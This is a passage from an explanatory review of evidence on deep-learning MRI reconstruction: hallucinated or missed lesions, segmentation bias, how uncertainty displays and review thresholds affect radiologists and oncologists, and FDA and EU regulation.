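Reader studies report more favourable results at moderate acceleration. In the brain study that Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite, readers judged every T2-weighted image fit for general diagnosis at 4×, but only 3% at 12×. However, readers judge acceptability by how an image looks, so a convincing hallucination would not lower their ratings.

Interchangeability trials test whether changing the scan changes the diagnosis. If two radiologists agree on 85% of patients when both read the standard scans, and on 84% when one reads the accelerated scans instead, changing the scan lowers agreement by one percentage point. The two scans count as interchangeable if this drop, after allowing for chance, stays below a limit set in advance, such as five points.

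Two trials published in *Radiology* in 2023 found that accelerated images could replace the standard ones. Johnson, Lin and colleagues tested 4× knee scans, and Almansour, Herrmann and colleagues tested accelerated spine scans.

This is better evidence than quality scores because it concerns the diagnosis, but it is still an average over patients. In the example above, a reconstruction that hid a lesion in one patient in 200 would lower agreement by at most half a percentage point and could easily still count as interchangeable. The standard scan used for comparison is often accelerated too, by conventional methods, so a reconstruction that is interchangeable with it need not be interchangeable with a fully sampled scan.

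In a larger trial, radiologists from across the United States read the same cases with both kinds of image. AuntMinnie's *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice* described the trial two years after it began but gave no final results. Earlier studies from New York University suggested that readers prefer the deep-learning images.

Newer studies mostly report that quality holds up:

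- *Accelerating brain T2-weighted imaging using artificial intelligence–assisted compressed sensing* (2025) shortened a brain scan from 159 to 35 seconds in 98 patients. The median quality score was 5 out of 5 for both the standard scan and the fast scan with deep-learning reconstruction.
- Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, had three readers assess scans of 47 patients. They compared two deep-learning methods with each other, so the improvement in their title is not an improvement over a standard reconstruction.
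- *Feasibility of deep learning-accelerated ultrafast T1-weighted VIBE Dixon imaging of the pelvis* (2026) tested scans that look for spread of prostate cancer. All three versions had a median quality of 4 out of 5, but scores for the fastest were slightly lower overall.

Readers do not always agree well enough for their ratings to mean much. Lyo and colleagues gave readers conventional and Deep Resolve images of 26 neuroradiology patients. The average ratings slightly favoured deep learning, at around 3.5 on a scale where 3 was neutral. But the readers agreed poorly with each other, with a coefficient of 0.06 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

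Lyo and colleagues interpret the inconsistent ratings as a sign that the two kinds of image are functionally equivalent, but poor agreement between readers can't establish that. If readers rate the same image very differently, the study might miss a real difference between the two methods as easily as find a false one.

### Small lesions and rare errors

Haller and colleagues asked vendors for the published studies of their products and received 93, covering 12,177 patients. Vendors may not have supplied every unfavourable study, so the collection could be somewhat biased in the products' favour. Of these studies, 94% assessed visual quality, but only 29% clearly analysed small lesions separately. 31% did not, and the remaining 40% were unclear.

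Of the 82 studies of tools that scanner makers install on their own machines, only 18 clearly analysed small lesions, compared with nine of the 11 studies of tools that work on finished images from any scanner. Half of all the studies concerned T2-weighted images, and none covered MRI of the blood vessels or of blood flow through tissue.

One study that did look for small lesions examined 33 patients with 94 brain metastases. Readers found 92% of the metastases on the accelerated scans, and Haller and colleagues report that five of the 94 were missed specifically on these scans. Metastases smaller than 4 mm that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed.

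The scan protocol was partly responsible because it lowered the resolution in two directions, although lowering it in one of them saves no time. A better protocol might have kept some of the lost lesions visible, so the result is not a general miss rate for accelerated MRI.

Haller and colleagues also show a brain scan shortened about fivefold with a commercial deep-learning tool, from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds. Several small white-matter lesions were still present in the faster scan but much less conspicuous, so a reader could overlook them.

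Haller and colleagues judge from this evidence that hallucinations have been poorly investigated but are probably rare at the acceleration recommended for clinical use. They point out that compressed sensing raised the same fears when it was new, and that hospitals now use it without much controversy.

The reader studies are compatible with that view but too small to confirm it. If one scan in 1,000 has a serious false or missing lesion, a study of 98 patients has a 91% chance of including none. At one in 100, the chance is still 37%. At the lower rate, a hospital that performs 10,000 accelerated scans a year would have about ten such errors a year.

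### Effects on outlines and treatment

Commercial deep-learning reconstruction can change measurements even when readers like the images. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* (2025) compared two scans from each of 36 people. The conventional scan used 2× parallel imaging and took 3 minutes 51 seconds. The other scan used 4× parallel imaging with Deep Resolve Boost and took 2 minutes 37 seconds.

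Software then segmented the hippocampus, a structure that doctors examine closely in epilepsy. The volume of the whole hippocampus matched between the scans, but the volumes of three of its subregions differed. The total can match even when the subregion volumes are wrong, because tissue that one subregion loses at an internal border goes to its neighbour.

A systematic difference matters most when doctors compare scans over time. Haller and colleagues warn that reconstruction networks slightly change image contrast, which could bias automatic measurements of brain volume when the earlier scans are conventional. Suppose a tumour measures 10 cm³ on a conventional scan, and the new reconstruction makes the software overestimate volume by 5%. An unchanged tumour would then appear to have grown to 10.5 cm³. If both scans used the same reconstruction, most of this error would cancel.

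The segmentation network may be equally confident about both scans, so its pixel probabilities need not give any warning.

In radiotherapy, the outline of a tumor determines where the dose goes. The study of 94 metastases compared the outlines that radiation oncologists drew on accelerated and standard images, and found no evidence of a difference. This is reassuring for metastases visible on both scans, but the result does not cover automatic segmentation.

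Neither study measured radiation dose, so the effect of a wrong outline on dose has to be inferred from geometry. If a round metastasis is 10 mm across and the outline is 1 mm too small all round, the outline encloses only 51% of its volume (0.8³). Radiotherapy plans usually add a safety margin, which could cover an error of this size. A metastasis that nobody outlined gets no margin, although whole-brain radiotherapy would still reach it.

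How much a wrong lesion count matters depends on the patient. Haller and colleagues consider one more tiny metastasis to be of limited relevance in someone who already has several larger ones. In a patient with no known metastases, missing one could hide the cancer's spread. In multiple sclerosis, a single new lesion that takes up contrast agent can affect the choice of treatment.

### Harm to patients

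These studies document missed metastases and false signals in the temporal lobes, but none reports a patient who was harmed by an error in a deep-learning reconstruction. Such errors could plausibly lead to an unnecessary biopsy, an untreated metastasis or a wrong change of medication.

The lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because most of the studies could not have detected harm. In 77 of the 93 studies that Haller and colleagues collected, researchers compared accelerated images directly with non-accelerated ones. When a patient had both scans, doctors could rely on the standard one if the two disagreed.

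In routine use, a patient has only the accelerated scan. Further tests may expose a lesion that the reconstruction falsely added, but a lesion that it removed will be missing from the radiologist's report. If the disease is diagnosed later, it will seem that the lesion was too small to see on the first scan or that the radiologist overlooked it. To tell these possibilities from a reconstruction error, the hospital would need to have kept the raw k-space data and to reconstruct the old scan in other ways. Even this would not help if the lesion lay entirely in the null space, because the k-space data would contain no signal from it.

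## What clinicians and regulators do with uncertainty information

A warning that an image or outline may be wrong helps a patient only if someone acts on it correctly. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such warnings far more often than their effect on the people who read them.

### An interval for tumour volume

A UCSF news article from July 2026, *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*, describes software that outlines meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours, and gives an interval for their volume. In the preprint behind the article, *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) checked whether the intervals were right, but did not test whether they help experts trust the software. The researchers call the effect on radiologists' work and decisions beyond the scope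 of the analysis.

The method uses five networks trained on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients. For every voxel, each network outputs a distribution of tumour probabilities instead of one number, an approach called evidential deep learning. The method combines the five distributions and calculates two extra volumes, which are the ends of the 95% interval. The smaller volume includes only voxels that look like tumour even at the low end of their probability range, and the larger includes every voxel that looks like tumour at the high end. The method therefore moves the whole border in or out, as if the errors at all border voxels were in the same direction.

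On 68 scans of 43 patients, the intervals from five networks of mixed designs contained the true tumour volume 93% of the time. Coverage was 87% with five networks of one design, and 66% or 72% with Monte Carlo dropout, depending on the dropout rate. The mixed ensemble did well, but Guennoun and colleagues had excluded tumours smaller than 0.3 cm³, which removed 25 of the 93 scans. A test on 353 patients from another hospital used the single-design ensemble and measured the Dice score, not coverage, so it does not establish that the intervals are reliable there. The intervals also tended to be wider for tumours that a neuroradiologist had rated as difficult, but the difference was not significant, probably because few cases were very difficult.

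Intervals for tumour volume are meant to help doctors tell growth from measurement error, but two correct intervals can overlap even when the scans show evidence of growth. Suppose a meningioma measures 10 cm³, with a 95% interval of 9 to 11, and a year later 11.5 cm³, with an interval of 10.5 to 12.5. A doctor might conclude from the overlap that the tumour has not changed. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, however, the 95% interval for the growth is 1.5 ± √(1² + 1²), or about 0.1 to 2.9 cm³, which excludes zero. The evidence of growth is stronger if the software tends to make the same error on both scans. Software for follow-up scans should therefore report an interval for the change in volume.

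### Five ways to show uncertainty

An interval is one of several forms in which uncertainty can reach a clinician, and each suits a different decision.

| Form | Decision it can change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Map over the image | where to look closely or correct an outline | unmarked areas seem safe, including those where a lesion is missing |
| Several images or outlines | whether to trust a finding, or which outline to use | a small set can omit a rare but important possibility |
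| Interval on a measurement | whether a tumour has grown or a value has crossed a treatment threshold | overlapping intervals can hide a real change |
| Score for each case or lesion | which cases to read first or more carefully | the score may mostly reflect something the reader can already see |
| Rule based on a score | whether a person checks the case, or the patient is scanned again | confident errors skip the check |

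*Explainability of AI Uncertainty* (2025) examined almost 2,000 multiple sclerosis lesions in 206 patients and found that a network's uncertainty about a lesion depended strongly on the lesion's size and shape, and on whether it involved the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Human experts said that similar factors made them less confident. This agreement is reassuring, but a radiologist who already knows that small lesions are difficult may learn little from the uncertainty score.

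Clinicians say they want uncertainty information. *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features* surveyed 18 medical professionals in Switzerland, who gave uncertainty marks on hand-drawn outlines a median usefulness of 8 out of 10. But people can like a display without making better decisions with it, so experiments that record what they do with the information are more useful.

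### Four oncologists and an uncertainty map

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment in Lund, Sweden, that they believed was the first of its kind in a clinical setting. Four radiation oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience corrected automatic outlines of the prostate and rectum on MRI scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with a coloured uncertainty map that they could blend with the scan.

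The outlines came from ten networks trained on different subsets of 434 patients. The map showed the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities at each voxel, from blue for agreement to red for disagreement.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Time saved with the map |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.5 minutes | 0.7 minutes (15%) |
| D | 7.0 minutes | 1.0 minute (14%) |
| E | 6.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes (33%) |

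Oncologist B only estimated the time, at seven minutes per patient with or without the map.

The map's main effect on the prostate outlines was in the areas it marked as certain, where the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels than before. Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain areas. The rectum outlines showed no clear trend. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines with the map, although one became more confident. Three of the four found the map helpful. Oncologist D did not, but D's ratings changed the most.

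Whether the 50% drop was good or bad can't be judged from this study, because it had no independent reference outline. The automatic outlines were close to what the oncologists wanted, with median Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 against the corrected versions, so many of the skipped edits may have been unnecessary, but some may have been needed. For one patient, oncologist B changed the prostate outline substantially without the map (a Dice score of 0.91 against the automatic outline) and hardly at all with it (0.98).

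The map's blue areas are also weaker evidence than they look, because the ten networks may share mistakes. Any two of them shared eight ninths of their training patients, and all ten learned from outlines drawn at the same hospital. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the map could cause overconfidence at a hospital with different outlining habits. One oncologist worried that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to make corrections outside the coloured region.

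The map may account for only part of the time saving. The session with the map always came second, so the oncologists had already seen every patient and may have been quicker or less thorough for that reason. A better experiment would randomise the order, compare the results with outlines from other experts, and include some wrong outlines that the map marks as certain.

### Over-reliance on AI

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a mammography experiment in which readers received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers did significantly worse.

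AI advice can still help on balance. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, the AI's advice led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The doctors did not see how certain the AI was. Ideally, showing them would help them keep more right diagnoses without correcting fewer wrong ones, but a doctor who ignored all uncertain advice would also miss some of the corrections.

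AI can also change people's confidence without changing their decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trainee radiologists, after seeing an AI's reading of a mammogram, changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their diagnostic category in only 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group in the study reread the mammograms without AI, so the AI may not have caused all of the increase. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found no significant change in confidence for either of its two readers.

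In a mammography study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference, AI software showed radiologists how reliable its results were by placing each case in one of three zones (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*). One zone meant that a positive AI result was reliable, another meant that a negative result was reliable, and the third suggested that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

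| | No AI | Standard AI | AI with reliability zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of negative readings that were right | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's article also gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Either figure would be a large improvement, but specificity (the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared) and readers' overall ability to tell cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from readers calling more cases positive.

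The cases were also very unlike those in ordinary screening. Without AI, a third of the negative readings were wrong, which is possible only if a large share of the women had cancer. In a screening programme, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies and tests in diverse screening populations are still needed.

None of these experiments gave readers a map of reconstruction uncertainty or several reconstructions of the same accelerated scan, so their results apply to those cases only by analogy.

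### Sending uncertain cases for review

A hospital could also use uncertainty to decide which cases a person checks. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026) argue that the usual tests of uncertainty estimates don't account for the thresholds a clinic would have to choose. They propose measuring how many of the outlines classed as high-confidence meet the quality standard.

The table shows possible results of applying three thresholds to 1,000 automatic outlines, 100 of which contain an error that matters. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of an imperfect uncertainty score.

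| Threshold | Sent for review | Errors caught | Sound cases reviewed | Errors missed | Passed cases that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 94.5% |
| Medium | 205 | 70 | 135 | 30 | 96.2% |
| Low | 450 | 90 | 360 | 10 | 98.2% |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold adds 110 reviews and catches 20 more errors, or one for every five or six reviews. Moving from medium to low catches another 20, but each requires about 12 reviews. The right choice depends on how an error would affect the patient. The high threshold might be justified if the error is a slightly wrong volume for a slow-growing tumour, while reviewing everything might be justified if the outline is used to direct radiation.

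Reviewers may not correct every error sent to them. If they correct 80% of the errors they receive, the medium threshold results in 56 corrections and leaves 44 errors. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases with equal care, only 20 errors would remain. The threshold therefore saves 795 reviews but leaves 24 more errors, unless the time saved lets reviewers look more carefully.

Errors from the reconstruction are harder to catch. Suppose the reconstruction removed a lesion from ten of the 900 apparently sound cases and left no sign of it in the image. The score does not distinguish these ten from the other 890, so at the medium threshold 15% of them, one or two, go to review. The reviewer sees the same image without the lesion and approves the outline.

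The right response to an uncertain case also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. If the scan recorded too little data, recording more can help, preferably while the patient is still in the scanner. If the border is ambiguous even on a full scan, a second expert's opinion is more useful. If the network wasn't trained on this kind of anatomy, a person may have to draw the outline by hand. A single score doesn't distinguish these causes, so it isn't enough to choose the response. The map in Lund mixed them, while Guennoun and colleagues show separate maps for ambiguous borders and for disagreement between networks, although they caution that the two can be hard to tell apart.

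### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a medical device that uses AI. For the labelling, which includes the user instructions, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain what the output means, describe all known limitations, and report performance for important groups of patients. It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates.

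If software finds 180 of 200 lesions in a test, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. This interval describes the software's overall performance, not the uncertainty in an individual patient's result, so it is the same for a patient with a sharp image and for one who moved throughout the scan.

The draft also recommends that manufacturers explain any additional metrics or visualisations that give context to the output, which could include displays of uncertainty. If users can switch overlays, heatmaps or quality indicators on and off, manufacturers should describe how this might affect decisions. The labelling recommendations do not include providing such displays.

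The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the "B-list", the documents the agency intended to publish, as resources permitted, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The recommendations are not binding.

The evidence for cleared reconstruction products also mostly concerns the product's overall performance. Test measurements and a radiologist's ratings, like those behind GE's December 2025 clearance, can support a claim about typical image quality, but a radiologist can't use them to identify which part of a new patient's image to doubt.

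In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it defines as devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or function (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). A diffusion model that reconstructs MRI scans seems to fit this definition, but an ordinary unrolled network probably does not. The risks discussed in the paper include hallucinations that look authentic to users (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

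Katten also notes the paper's concern that generative devices are non-deterministic. This is a fault in a chatbot that gives two different answers to the same medical question, but in a posterior sampler the differences between outputs indicate uncertainty. A deterministic network can return the same hallucination every time, so a rule that simply rewarded repeatable output would favour a network whose repeated outputs don't reveal the error.

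Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two ideas in the paper that would suit uncertainty tools. In "shadow deployment", a device runs on real patients' data without affecting their care, so before relying on a referral threshold, a hospital could learn how many errors it would miss. After approval, clinicians could periodically review a sample of cases. For a referral rule, that sample would have to include cases the software had passed as certain, because otherwise nobody checks those. The paper sets no requirements, and comments closed on 19 October 2026.

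### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and give users information that helps them interpret its output. They will also have to design the system so that the people who oversee it can remain aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties, and they do not yet apply to medical devices.

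Neither the Act nor the FDA's documents require a device to state its uncertainty for each patient. A company can therefore sell a reconstruction network that returns a single image with no warning about uncertainty. Under the FDA's draft, a company that adds an uncertainty map would be expected to explain it and, if users can switch the map off, describe how doing so affects their decisions. Companies have little evidence for that description, and leaving the map out is easier.
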